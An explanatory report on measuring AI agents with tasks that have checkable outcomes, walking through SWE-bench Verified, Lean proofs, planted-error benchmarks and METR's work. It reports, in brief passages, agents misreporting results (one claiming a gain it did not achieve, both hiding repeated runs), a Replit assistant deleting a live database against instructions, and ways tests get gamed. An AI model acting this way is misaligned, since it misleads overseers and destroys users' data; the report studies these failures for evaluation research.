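# Measuring AI agents on narrow tasks with known correct outcomes

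## The parts of an agent test, and one task from start to finish

An AI agent is a language model that works toward a goal over many steps, using tools such as a command line, a browser or a database. An agent asked to repair a program opens a file, runs a command and uses the result to choose its next step, sometimes for hours, whereas a chatbot writes its answer and stops. The agent's success depends on the state of the program when it finishes. One way to measure an agent's ability is to give it a small task whose correct outcome is already known or can be checked by machine, and count how often it succeeds.

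The model in an agent only produces text. The scaffold, a program around the model, gives it tools and memory and runs it in a loop. On each turn, the scaffold runs the command the model has written, returns the output, and keeps a record of the step. The test environment consists of the files, software, websites or simulated users the agent works with during a test. Before the test is run, its builders set the ground truth, which is the outcome or set of outcomes that counts as correct, independently of the agent. They usually also have a reference solution, which they know to be correct. It proves that the task can be solved and lets them check the grader, the procedure that compares the agent's result with the ground truth and records a pass or a fail. During a run, the scaffold presents the task, the agent works in the environment until it stops or uses up its allowance, and the grader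 inspects the result.

The standard test for language models used to be an exam with fixed answers, such as MMLU, a large collection of multiple-choice questions. In 2023, SWE-bench introduced tasks that required models to repair real faults in real software, and GAIA introduced questions with short answers that take web searches and other tools to find. τ-bench followed in 2024 with simulated customers who want, for instance, to change a flight. Researchers have since audited these early agent tests, and developers have begun to retire them. In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) assessed ten popular agent tests and found flaws that can distort the scores in at least seven. In *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting results on SWE-bench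 Verified, the best-known version of SWE-bench, which it had helped create. SWE-bench Verified is still a good place to learn how an agent test works, since its tasks, solutions and tests are all public.

### A fault in a login function

SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks, drawn from the 2,294 in the original SWE-bench. To select them, OpenAI had three software engineers review each of 1,699 tasks, and removed those with unclear descriptions or unfair tests. Each task combines a problem reported in one of twelve open-source Python projects with the repair that fixed it.

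One of the projects is Django, a framework for building websites, and one of its tasks is django-11451. The number is that of the pull request, the proposed change to the code, that solved the problem. The problem itself was minor. Augustin (2019), in *ModelBackend.authenticate() shouldn't make a database query when username is None*, reported that Django's standard login function did useless work. At the time the function went through these steps:

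1. If the caller has supplied no username, look for one under whatever name this site uses for its login field, such as "email".
2. Ask the database for the user with that username.
3. If no such user exists, hash the password anyway (put it through a deliberately slow scrambling computation) and return nothing.
4. If the user exists, check the password and return the user.

A Django site can have several login methods. When a visitor's credentials were for another method, this function could receive `None`, Python's marker for a missing value, for both the username and password. It then searched the database for a user without a username, though Django requires every user to have one, and could then run the slow hashing.

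Augustin pasted the function into the report, marked the wasteful spot with a comment and suggested returning immediately `if username is None or password is None`. An agent that reads the report to the end will therefore find the answer in it. This makes django-11451 easy to follow, but it also affects what the task can measure.

### What the agent receives and what it does

Each SWE-bench task record contains the text of the report, a pointer to the exact version of the repository (the project's files and their history) from before the repair, the human repair, the new tests, and two lists of test names. The agent gets the report and the repository. It should not see anything else, and SWE-bench's documentation includes a warning not to look at the human repair.

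Whoever runs the benchmark chooses the scaffold and much of the environment. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* describes one such setup. Epoch AI is a research group that still publishes scores on the benchmark but labels it "Flawed". The repository sits in a container, a sealed-off Linux system, without network access. Epoch AI deletes the repository's history from after the report because it contains the human repair. The model can run commands and view or edit files. It takes one action at a time, then receives the output and a reminder of how many tokens (word fragments, the unit in which models read and write) it has left. The limit is two million tokens, not counting text the system has stored from earlier turns. Epoch AI has seen models reach it only when something had gone badly wrong, such as a model getting stuck in a loop.

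These choices affect the score. In February 2026 Epoch AI upgraded its scaffold, environments and token limits together, and the key models it retested scored significantly higher. A SWE-bench Verified score therefore reflects both the model and the setup, so two laboratories that report different scores may have tested equally good models.

*Task-Efficient Agent Evaluation Using Cached Traces* (2026) describes an agent's run on a neighbouring Django task, django-11099. Django's username check accepted names that ended in a line break. The agent searched for the file that contained the check, opened it and found the faulty pattern in two places. It tried to reproduce the fault with two scripts of its own, but both crashed because they lacked Django's settings. A third script, which tested the patterns on their own, did run. After the agent had edited the two lines, that script confirmed that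 the new patterns rejected the line break, though the agent never showed that the old ones had accepted it. An experienced programmer might object to that omission, but it doesn't affect the grade, because the grader checks only the code that the agent leaves behind.

On django-11451, the same routine would lead to the file with the login function and the spot Augustin had marked. The human repair, which serves as the reference solution, only adds Augustin's two lines to the function. They come after the code that looks for a username under another name and before the database query.

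### How the grader reaches its verdict

The grader runs tests on the repaired code rather than comparing it with those two lines. Tests are small programs that call the code and check what happens. OpenAI describes two sets. Tests in the first set fail on the original code and pass after a correct fix. Those in the second, called regression tests, pass both before and after a correct fix, so they catch damage to the rest of the code.

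Debian's *test_auth_backends.py*, a copy of Django's tests for its login methods from a later release, contains a test for exactly the behaviour Augustin wanted. It calls the login function with no credentials, with only a username, and with only a password. Each time, the function must make no database queries and compute no password hashes. On the old code, all three calls reach the database, so the test fails. With the human repair in place, none of them do. The test is stricter than the report's title, which mentions only a missing username. An agent that guarded only against that case would fail, because a call with a username and no password would still reach the database. The stricter test is fair because the body of the report states both conditions.

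Other tests in the same file show why regression tests are useful. One checks that the function computes one hash whether or not the user exists. Hashing a password for a nonexistent user keeps the response times similar. As an earlier report to Django explained, a login that fails instantly for unknown users and slowly for real ones lets an attacker find out which accounts exist. An agent that had just read a complaint about needless hashing might well delete the line that does this hashing as wasteful. If it had also added the guard, it would pass the new test but fail this one.

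Another test logs in a user with an email address in place of a username. Suppose the agent writes the correct two lines but puts them at the top of the function, before the search for a username under another name. The function then finds no username, stops immediately, and rejects a valid email address and password. This mistake is easy to make. When OpenAI prompted GPT-5.2 to recall the repair from memory, the model put the right two lines in this wrong position, and OpenAI still described the answer as the exact human patch. A reader comparing the two pieces of code can miss this difference, but the test catches it immediately.

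The grader records a pass if every test in both sets passes, and a fail otherwise. So an agent that broke only the email login gets the same result as one that never opened the file.

### Why this is harder to grade than an exam

On MMLU the model picks one of four letters and the grader compares the letter with a key. The ground truth is one character long. Nobody needs to interpret the answer, and the worst that can go wrong in the grading is an error in the key or a letter that the grader fails to find in the model's reply. (Blind guessing does get a quarter of the questions right, but everyone knows that and can allow for it.)

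An agent's output has no such fixed form. Zhu and colleagues list text, code and edited files as typical outputs, and note that they are hard to verify. Many different outputs can also be correct. On django-11099, the human programmer changed only the symbol that marks the end of the username pattern, while the agent in the published account changed the symbols at both ends. The two patterns accept the same usernames. On django-11451, an agent could reverse the condition and run the rest of the function only if both username and password are present. The code would be laid out very differently but behave the same way. A grader that required an exact match with the reference solution would reject both of these correct alternatives.

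So the ground truth for such a task is a range of acceptable behaviour, and the tests check a few points in that range. Because the task has many steps, the agent can also fail for reasons that don't arise with an exam question, such as a missing package or a website that has gone down. The record will show the same fail as it would for a bad repair.

### From the ability to the recorded pass

People read a score to learn about an ability, such as repairing software, but the score is a count of recorded passes. Zhu and colleagues identify two links between the ability and the count, and every score depends on both.

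The first link is between having an ability and completing the task. A task has task validity if an agent can solve it if and only if the agent has the ability the task is meant to test. This link breaks when a task is impossible as set, so that even a capable agent fails, or when it has a shortcut that lets an incapable agent succeed. τ-bench, for example, includes requests the agent should refuse, such as changing a non-refundable ticket. Zhu and colleagues tested an agent that only returned empty replies, and it passed 38% of the airline tasks, more than an agent built on GPT-4o.

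The second link is between doing the task and getting a recorded pass. A test has outcome validity if a recorded pass means that the agent did the task. The link fails when the grader accepts a wrong outcome (a false pass) or rejects a correct one (a false fail). Both have happened in SWE-bench Verified, where some tests miss wrong repairs and others require details that the issue report never mentioned.

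The task validity of django-11451 depends on which ability it is meant to measure. It provides very little evidence that an agent can trace a fault to its cause, because the issue report gives both the cause and the fix. It is better evidence that an agent can find its way around a large, unfamiliar codebase and make a described change without breaking anything, at least for a model that has not memorised the fix.

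Outcome validity looks stronger here, but the tests leave a gap. An agent might write `if not username or not password`, a common Python idiom that looks equivalent to Augustin's line. It also catches empty strings, which are different from missing values, so the function would reject an empty password that it used to check. This change may not matter to anybody, but none of the tests described above includes an empty string, so they would not detect it. A few more lines of test code could close that gap. The report would still contain the fix, and only a different task description could solve that problem.

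## When the correct outcome of a task counts as known

The fault in Django's login function has a known repair because a programmer had already written one. A task can also have a known correct outcome before anyone has the answer, as long as there is a reliable way to check whether an answer is correct. For example, someone who sets the task of splitting a large number into two smaller factors may not know the factors, but can check a proposed pair by multiplying them together.

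If a test's author already has the answer to a task, the task is known to be possible, but the answer can leak, and the test can only include problems that someone has already solved. If the author has only a way to check answers, there is no answer to leak, and the task can be of any difficulty. But if agents keep failing, it is hard to tell whether they are weak or the task is impossible, and a mistake in the check invalidates the results.

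### Proofs that a computer can check

Mathematics has the strongest checks of this second kind. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Such a proof has too many steps for a person to check, so a computer checks them. Lean is the language mathematicians most often use for this. Writing formal proofs used to be very slow. Hales puts the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, at about 20 years of human work. In September 2026 Anthropic announced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that its AI had written in 11 days.

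Fermat's Last Theorem already had a human proof to follow. The Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, had none until November 20, 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof found with the company's AI, Claude. It came as 17 million lines of Lean. A day later Lean's users certified it as correct. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) gives four grounds for this:

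1. The formal statement of the hypothesis is right. It is part of Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, and experts in Lean and in number theory had vetted it.
2. The code compiles. Dozens of people ran it and got the same raw proof file.
3. The code proves that statement and no other. Two independent tools compared Alpöge's theorem with a separate file that contains only Mathlib's version.
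4. The proof is valid. Several checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted the raw file, which could not run any malicious code hidden in the original.

Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports a separate check with the same result. He also confirmed that the theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms, the assumptions that every Lean proof may use. Without this axiom check, readers could accept a proof that adds the desired conclusion as an extra axiom. In *Palomar*, his announcement of a registry for Lean proofs, Tao (2026) warns readers to look for this trick.

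Three of the four grounds are mechanical. The first is not, because no program can tell whether a formal statement expresses what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about mathematicians learning Lean, shows how easily a formal statement can differ from the intended theorem. Its example looks like Fermat's Last Theorem: for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if n is at least 3, then aⁿ + bⁿ does not equal cⁿ. But Lean counts zero as a natural number, and setting a, b and c to zero makes the two sides equal. The statement is therefore false, even though it compiles.

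That mistake is fairly harmless, since every attempt to prove a false statement would fail. A mistake that makes the statement trivially true does more damage. Suppose the author had accidentally typed "if n is less than 0". No natural number is less than 0, so the statement would be true because it covers no cases, and a one-line proof would pass.

Lean code may not contain the theorem that people associate with it. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, about 290 of them with Lean code. Xena counts around 38 whose code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never claimed that it did, but a reader who saw "checked in Lean" beside the title could easily have assumed so. Some statements are also too long to inspect at a glance. The classification of finite simple groups, for which the company Axiom announced a formal proof, takes about 5,600 lines of definitions to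 state, and according to Xena, nobody is known to claim to have checked them all carefully. The best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's code proves it, presumably because a mistake in a definition would probably have made the theorem false.

The Riemann hypothesis was a much easier case because people had written its formal statement into Mathlib well before there was a proof, as *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) records. They had no stake in making the statement easy to prove.

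### Human solutions, running code, simulators and experts

Few tasks have a check as strong as Lean's. Most agent tests take their ground truth from other sources, each of which is incomplete in a different way.

A historical human solution, such as the repairs behind SWE-bench, proves that the task is possible and that somebody wanted it done. The solution may still have faults, and there may be other good ones. If it is public, a model may also have seen it in training.

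An executable check, such as Django's tests, accepts solutions that nobody foresaw but covers only the cases it runs, whereas a formal proof covers every case. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026), an account of using AI agents for economic theory, makes the same distinction for a verifier that looks for flaws in mathematical claims. When the verifier finds none, this shows only that the claim survived those particular attempts.

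Simulators can supply correct answers where no real-world record exists. *TerraBench* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) presents 403 Earth-science tasks built partly on simulators of crops, building energy demand and city traffic. A task might change the conditions and require the agent to find the result. The same inputs always give the same output, so the correct answer is exact and repeatable, but it is correct only for the simulator. The test doesn't check whether a real field would yield as much as the simulated one.

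The same benchmark has tasks based on figures from published scientific documents, where either the published number or the number that the tools produce could be taken as correct. Nguyen and colleagues use the published number for comparison and don't let anyone simply copy it in as the answer. These tasks were hard to get right, and only 38.4% of the proposed ones survived review, compared with 50.9% for the benchmark as a whole.

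When no program can check an answer, benchmark builders rely instead on agreement among experts. The usual measure is Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement two people would reach by chance. If they agree on a share p of the items, and chance alone would produce a share c, then kappa is (p − c) / (1 − c). It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. When Nguyen and colleagues had annotators independently review a sample of the worked solutions, kappa was 0.694. If chance agreement had been 50%, this would mean the annotators agreed on about 85% of items.

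That level of agreement is respectable for difficult material, but experts still disagree on whether a sizeable share of items pass or fail, and an agent's score can't be more certain than the labels it is based on. Agreement also can't reveal a mistake that all the experts share.

### Errors planted in research papers

Test designers can avoid much of this uncertainty by building the answer into the task. For example, to test whether a program can spot errors in research papers, they can plant errors in papers, keep a list of them, which is correct by construction, and count how many the program reports.

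In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott (2026) test how far AI verifiers can be trusted to check AI-generated economics papers. Their project generated 1,000 such papers between January and April 2026, each estimating the effect of some policy, and checking them all by hand would have cost too much. To test the verifiers, they drew up a classification of research errors, called CRED, and built a benchmark based on it.

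The main result is a rise in recall, the share of planted errors that a verifier finds. Early reasoning models, from about eighteen months before the study, found around 30%. By February 2026 the best models found five in six, and in July OpenAI's Codex 5.6 Sol reached 99%. The lowest price of achieving 50% recall also fell roughly 90-fold in a year.

The 99% comes from papers with one planted error each. Recall falls when a paper contains several errors, as real papers may. The figure also covers only the types of error in the CRED classification, which Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott don't claim is complete.

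A more basic limit of planting errors is that it measures a verifier's recall but not its precision, the share of its reports that are right. Recall alone isn't enough, because a verifier that flagged every sentence would have perfect recall and nobody would want to use it. Suppose a verifier reads 100 papers with one planted error each and makes 300 reports, 99 of which match the planted errors. Its recall is 99%, but its precision could be anywhere from 33%, if the other 201 reports are all false alarms, to 100%, if they are all real mistakes that the papers already contained. We can't calculate precision from the list of planted errors because nobody knows what else is wrong with the papers.

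Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott measured precision separately by having an expert judge the reports, which brings back the human judgement that planting had avoided. They did this for an older model, Codex 5.5, which had the best recall when they chose it. The 99% recall and the precision result therefore come from different models and shouldn't be combined to judge either one.

### A human result that the agent hasn't seen

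A task's author can plant an answer in the task if they can invent that answer themselves. They can't do this for a task such as inventing a better way to train an AI model, but they may be able to use a method that researchers invented recently and the agent hasn't seen. The researchers' result then shows how much improvement was possible.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test that Epoch AI built on this idea. The yardstick was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent technique in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Two agents, running on GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, each received 3,000 GPU-hours and were told to develop a new training technique that would beat a strong existing one. They had no internet access, but they could invent something quite unlike SDPO, because only the size of the improvement counted.

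This kind of score is the agent's gain as a fraction of the human gain. In a made-up example where the existing method scored 50 and SDPO scored 60, an agent whose method scored 51.5 would get 15%. Sol's actual result was 15%. Owen and Bye found that Fable 5's technique did not improve performance, although the agent claimed it did.

Arriving at the 15% figure took some judgement. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain, but it made training much slower, so the researchers compared scores after similar amounts of running time. They also had to exclude improvements due to luck. Both agents had repeated nearly identical training runs, which gives random variation more chances to produce a good score, and neither was open about this in its write-up. Although the measure was fixed in advance, a grader that used each agent's best reported score would have been wrong about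 both.

A withheld result guarantees that an improvement of that size is possible, so an impossible task can't explain a poor score. An agent could in principle do better than the humans did. The withheld result is also only one result, and two agents that fell far short of SDPO might have matched another paper from the same month. Epoch AI presents its findings as early findings to be repeated with other papers.

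A test of invention can also become outdated quickly, even if the task stays the same, because models may have trained on the answer. By the time the write-up was ready, newer models had appeared whose training data probably included the SDPO paper. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score, partly by rebuilding SDPO, and even searched the starting code for the name. Owen and Bye attribute its score mostly to memory. Claude Fable 5.1 also started to implement SDPO, but gave up after several bad experiments. Neither model matched the original paper. Their results are still evidence of how well they can carry out a known idea, but the test no longer measured whether they could invent it.

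### What makes a task suitable

These cases show that a task must meet six conditions for a machine to grade it meaningfully. A task can easily meet five of them and fail the other.

The outcome must first be determinate, meaning that two careful people who know the facts should reach the same verdict. "Make the login function less wasteful" doesn't meet this standard, since one reviewer may care about speed and another about short code. Django's test for the same complaint does meet it, because the test only counts queries and hashes. Making a task determinate usually means dropping part of the original goal, and the dropped part is worth examining.

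Checking an answer also has to take less work than doing the task. A benchmark may need thousands of verdicts, and if each one takes an expert as long as the task itself, there won't be many. Checking can still be demanding. When the mathematician behind Xena tried to compile Anthropic's 13 million lines on Fermat's Last Theorem, his computer ran out of memory, and Anthropic had to lend him a machine with 96 processor cores, though this was still far less work than writing the proof. Checking comes closer to the work of the task itself in Epoch AI's test, because researchers had to go through every result by hand to separate real gains from lucky ones.

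The answer must stay the same for as long as the test is in use. The answer to "Has anyone proved the Riemann hypothesis?" was no for 167 years, but a test written in October 2026 would have had the wrong answer by December. Adding a date to the question fixes this. For tasks on live websites, where prices and pages change every day, Zhu and colleagues recommend freezing the whole environment when the benchmark is released. Freezing keeps the answer correct, but it can't stop models from learning the answer, as happened with SDPO.

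An agent should not be able to pass a task by guessing. This is hard to ensure when the agent should refuse a request, because the correct outcome is often that nothing changes. After a request to change a non-refundable ticket, the airline's database should look the same as before, as it would if the agent did nothing. That is why the agent that gave only empty replies did so well on τ-bench. A benchmark can address this by pairing each such request with a nearly identical one that the rules allow, and giving credit only when the agent gets both right. An agent that always refuses then scores zero, and one that chooses at random between refusing and complying passes about a quarter of the pairs. Short-answer questions have a similar weakness if the grader only looks for the right words somewhere in the reply, because an agent can pass by listing every possible answer. Zhu and colleagues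 advise benchmark builders to guard against this.

The ground truth must be independent of both the solver and whatever produced the check. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026), a study of coding agents that rebuild old software from its specifications, describes a case where the check lacked this independence. For some tasks, a reference program had generated the reference answers. The benchmark's builders tested the grader against that same program, so the two were bound to agree perfectly. The program used the wrong timing convention, contradicting a worked example in its own specification. The error became apparent only when three language models produced identical logs that ran one step ahead of the reference. The builders had first blamed the model for nearly every defect they eventually found in the benchmark.

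The three models could also have shared a mistake, so their agreement was only a reason to investigate; the worked example supplied the independent evidence. The same risk arises whenever one AI model writes the answer key and a similar model takes the test. *Theorist Toolbox* notes that a flawed step would go unnoticed if the proposer and verifier both accepted it. For the Riemann proof, Lean's users took the statement from Mathlib and used checkers written by several people, largely to guard against this risk.

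Finally, the list of acceptable answers must be complete. Suppose the task is to book a Friday flight for under $300, and three flights qualify. If the ground truth contains only the flight that the task's author booked, a good agent that picks among the three at random will be marked wrong two times out of three. Zhu and colleagues therefore want the ground truth to include every state that a successful agent could leave behind. The task's author can list all three flights, or can check directly that a booking exists, is for Friday, and cost less than $300. Checking conditions is generally safer when there are many good solutions, but the checks can miss problems, such as a second booking that nobody wanted.

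Even a single correct answer has many spellings. *Where the Verifier Fails* (2026) reports that two settings of the same answer-checking software disagreed on 49.9% of pairs of equivalent answers. With measured quantities, the acceptable answers form a range, and someone has to choose its width. In TerraBench the permitted error is

λ = max(τ_abs, τ_rel × |y|, f)

where y is the true value, τ_abs is a fixed allowance, τ_rel is a proportion of the true value, and f is a minimum for that type of quantity. For a true value of 200, a fixed allowance of 2, a proportion of 5% and a minimum of 1, the permitted error is 10, and any answer from 190 to 210 passes. Nothing in the mathematics says that 5% is right. The annotators reviewed the numerical answers by hand to make sure that they were neither unrealistically strict nor too permissive, so there is some expert judgement inside this mechanical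 grader as well.

### The work that nobody can check

These six conditions admit tasks such as repairing a stated fault or proving a given theorem, but exclude deciding which fault deserves attention or which theorem is worth proving. Critics object that checkable tasks are therefore a biased sample of valuable work, and that the bias probably makes agents look more capable than they are. If a machine can grade a task, developers can train a model on it by rewarding the attempts that pass, so one would expect agents to improve fastest on the kind of task that the tests contain.

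There is some evidence for this. In one trial, agents worked on the questions of two papers that were not yet public. They did all the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected both results. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, an account by the researchers who ran the trial, lists creativity and judgement among the things the agents lacked, and treats their ability at verifiable tasks as a separate matter. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real work from Epoch AI's own office. None met the standard for an employee, including the two that lead Epoch AI's general index of capabilities.

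The usual reply is that most open tasks have some parts that can be checked. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott give the example of an AI-written policy paper that claims to use certain data from the US Census Bureau, to apply a certain statistical method, and to find an effect of 15 percentage points with a p-value of 0.02. A verifier with access to the data and code could check whether each of these claims is true. Whether the policy was worth studying is a different sort of question, but even a paper on a good question is worthless if its data don't exist.

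EconoTimes' *Carnegie Mellon Researchers Find Integrity Problems in 114 AI Research Papers* (2026) describes a Carnegie Mellon University study in which researchers assessed 135 AI-written papers and found integrity defects in 114 of them. Integrity is only part of what makes research good, yet checking it alone ruled out 84% of the papers. The check could not identify good papers, however, as none of the remaining 21 met all the criteria that scientists had set. A partial check therefore puts an upper limit on success at an open task, here 21 papers in 135, and the true figure can be anywhere from zero to that limit.

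## What makes a task narrow

Tasks that meet these conditions tend to be narrow. A narrow task has a stated goal, a fixed starting state, limited tools and permissions, and a definite end. Narrowness is a matter of degree, and a task can be narrow in some respects but not others. The Django repair is narrow on all six dimensions below, while the job of maintaining Django's login system is wide on all of them.

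| Dimension | The Django repair | Looking after Django's logins |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | No query or hash when the username or password is missing | Keep logins fast and secure |
| Starting state | One exact version of the code | Whatever the code looks like that week |
| Tools and permissions | Commands and files in a sealed container | Changes to the public repository |
| Length | Probably under an hour for a programmer | Years |
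| Other people and systems | None | Users, other maintainers, websites that run Django |
| End | The agent stops or runs out of tokens | Somebody else takes over |

METR, a research non-profit that measures what AI agents can do, defines a task's length as the time a skilled human needs to complete it. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* counts only work that can't easily be split up, so 1,000 one-hour maths problems make a one-hour task done 1,000 times. The length also depends on who METR times. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix faults in METR's own software as the people who maintained it. The maintainers already knew things that the task description left out.

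Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AM-Bench*, measured what happens when a narrow task loses some of its limits. They took 48 tasks and wrote versions in which the goal, the context (such as which input to use) or the constraints (what the agent may do) were vague or missing. They ran five models in four scaffolds, three times on each version, and graded every run against the original, complete task. These are the results for the complete version and the three with something missing:

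| Version | Finished the task | Kept to the rules | Did both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% |
| Context missing | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% |
| Constraints missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% |

When the request left out the rules, the agents finished as often as before but never succeeded, because every finished run had broken at least one of them. The zero success rate is therefore weak evidence about the agents' competence. It does show that following the rules is part of the correct outcome, even when the finished work looks the same either way.

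The figure for missing goals also understates what agents can do, because an agent that stopped to ask what the user wanted got no reply, and the run counted as unfinished. Huang and colleagues estimate that full answers to such questions would have raised success from 12.5% to 36.6%.

### Narrow tasks that are hard, long, real or risky

Finding a security flaw in one program is a narrow task because the program is fixed, the agent needs only a copy of it, and an input that exploits it proves that the flaw exists. The task can still be extremely hard, particularly if experts have been searching the same code for years.

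Anyone can judge a task's narrowness from its description and set-up, but its difficulty depends on who attempts it. *CoworkerBench* (2026) tests agents as coworkers in an organisation, and only one of its 100 tasks was solved at least once by every configuration. The particular pairing of model and task accounted for the largest share of the variation in pass rates (36.5%), so a task that is easy for one strong model may well be too hard for another. The task's general difficulty accounted for 24.2% and the model's general strength for 18.3%, and the rest was due to chance differences between runs.

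Narrow tasks can be long. One task in RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks that METR uses, is to write a fast piece of code for a graphics chip. The task has a single measurable result, and its designers expected it to take an expert about eight hours.

Short tasks can be hard for agents. In *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a test of agents that operate a computer, 44.4% of the tasks that should take a skilled person under half an hour were hard for agents. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's data on 228 software tasks and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is therefore a much smaller step for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases in length. One possible reason is that human times for short tasks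 include a lot of reading. Kwa and colleagues watched recordings of tasks that took 5 to 15 minutes and found that people spent between a quarter and three quarters of the time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer.

A narrow task need not be artificial either. The Django report was a real user's complaint, and it included a suggested fix. *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025) points out that many open-source projects ask for suggested fixes in their report forms, so including one need not be a flaw in the benchmark. Some of METR's narrow tasks are artificial, such as a multiple-choice question about which of four files is most likely to contain a password.

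A narrow task can still have high stakes. Deleting a customer's booking takes one command and changes one record, and a program can check the result exactly. But if the agent deletes the wrong booking, a customer may not find out until they get to the airport.

### A narrow task given to a general agent

An agent's permissions limit what it can do, while the wording of its task limits only what it is asked to do. Suppose an airline asks two agents to delete the same booking. One has a single tool, which cancels a booking belonging to the customer it is talking to. The other has an administrator's password for the whole database. The task is equally narrow for both, but only the first agent is narrow, because the second could delete every booking the airline has.

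*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites a case in which an AI assistant from the software company Replit deleted a live database despite instructions forbidding it. The instructions were clear enough, but the assistant could still delete the database, and nothing outside the model stopped it.

Instructions work most of the time. Huang and colleagues deliberately gave their agents some tools that the rules forbade them to use, such as access to protected information. When the description included the rules, the agents followed them in 98.7% of runs, which leaves about 37 violations in 2,880 runs. Removing the forbidden tools would have prevented these violations whatever the request said, but some tools are also needed for legitimate work.

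The agent's access also affects what a test has to check. For the single-tool agent, checking one booking will probably cover everything that matters. An agent with the administrator's password might delete the right booking but also damage something else, so the grader has to inspect everything the agent can reach. Test builders often avoid this by limiting the agent's access during the test, as Epoch AI does with its sealed container. The score then describes the model inside that container, and a company that gives the same model wider access is using an agent the test did not cover.

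### A refund request

Suppose a customer writes to an airline, "I'd like my money back for my flight." The airline has a written policy: a full refund within 24 hours of booking, and after that only if the airline cancels the flight. This sounds like a narrow task, but it has no correct outcome until the test's author has settled several details:

1. The booking. The author has to decide who the customer is, which flight they mean, when they bought it and what they paid.
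2. The time. A ticket bought at 3 pm on Monday is refundable at 2 pm on Tuesday but not at 4 pm.
3. The meaning of the policy. It doesn't state whether moving a flight to the next day counts as cancelling it.
4. The agent's powers. It may or may not be able to issue the refund itself, offer a voucher, or pass the customer to a human.
5. The customer's reactions. If a refused customer would accept a voucher, the result depends on whether the agent offers one.
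6. The end. The conversation could finish when the customer is satisfied, when they give up, or when a human takes over.

Once these are fixed, the correct outcome is a state of the airline's database. If the customer is entitled to a refund, the booking is cancelled, $240 goes back to the original card, and nothing else changes. Otherwise the database stays the same, unless the author has allowed for a voucher.

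Fixing the details removes much of the judgement from the job. Real customers forget which flight they booked or leave out the fact that decides the case. A good airline clerk notices when the policy gives an absurd result, and may make an exception for someone whose mother has just died. Whoever writes the test must either leave such cases out or declare one answer correct, and an airline's managers might not agree on which one.

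### "Improve this codebase"

This request to improve the code doesn't specify whether to make it faster, easier to read or more secure. The task has no correct outcome until somebody chooses the kind of improvement, how to measure it and how much is enough, as well as the version of the code, the machine it runs on, the behaviour that must stay the same and the files the agent may change.

RE-Bench contains a specific version of this task. The agent gets a script that fine-tunes a language model (trains it further on new examples), and has to cut the script's running time as much as possible without changing its behaviour. The score depends on how long the new script takes to train on 1,000 examples. The task has no natural pass mark, so Kwa and colleagues based one on human performance. An agent passes if it matches the average score of experts who spent between seven and nine hours on the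 task.

Any script that behaves the same as the original and is fast enough now counts as correct, even if no human can read it. The agent also no longer has to work out what was wrong with the code, because somebody has already decided it was too slow. In ordinary software work, that decision may be the hard part.

SWE-bench Verified keeps only problems that come with this kind of detail. Brand and Denain report that 87% of its tasks are bug fixes, 9% are requests for new features and 4% are refactorings, which change the structure of code but not its behaviour. Reviewers judged that 91% would take less than an hour for an engineer who knew the code. Brand and Denain attribute this to how the tasks were selected. The benchmark's builders kept only changes that came with new tests, which favours small, isolated bugs, and human reviewers then removed unclear reports.

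Refactoring is a large part of what a programmer might mean by "improve this codebase", but it suits this format badly. SWE-bench requires a test that fails on the old version of the code and passes on the new one, and there is usually no such test if the code behaves the same before and after.

### How METR rates messiness

METR has tried to measure how much difference such omissions make. Kwa and colleagues scored their longer tasks by counting how many of 16 factors that make real work messier than a test applied to each one. The factors include an environment that changes on its own, a serious chance of an irreversible mistake, real-time coordination with others, scoring rules that are only partly stated, and no way to check an answer along the way. The average task scored 3.2 out of 16, and none scored above 8. They estimated that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and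 15.

In a 2025 analysis of models released between 2023 and 2025, each extra point of messiness was associated with a roughly 8.1% lower success rate among tasks of the same length. However, success rates improved at a similar pace on messier and cleaner tasks. On tasks of under an hour, they rose by 40 percentage points in both groups between January 2023 and May 2025.

Transformer's *Against the METR graph* argues that METR should have emphasized that no model in the data succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half of the tasks, because those tasks are more realistic. That is a fair complaint about how to describe the agents of the time, but it doesn't undermine the finding that agents improved. The 30% figure also should not be taken as a description of today's much stronger models.

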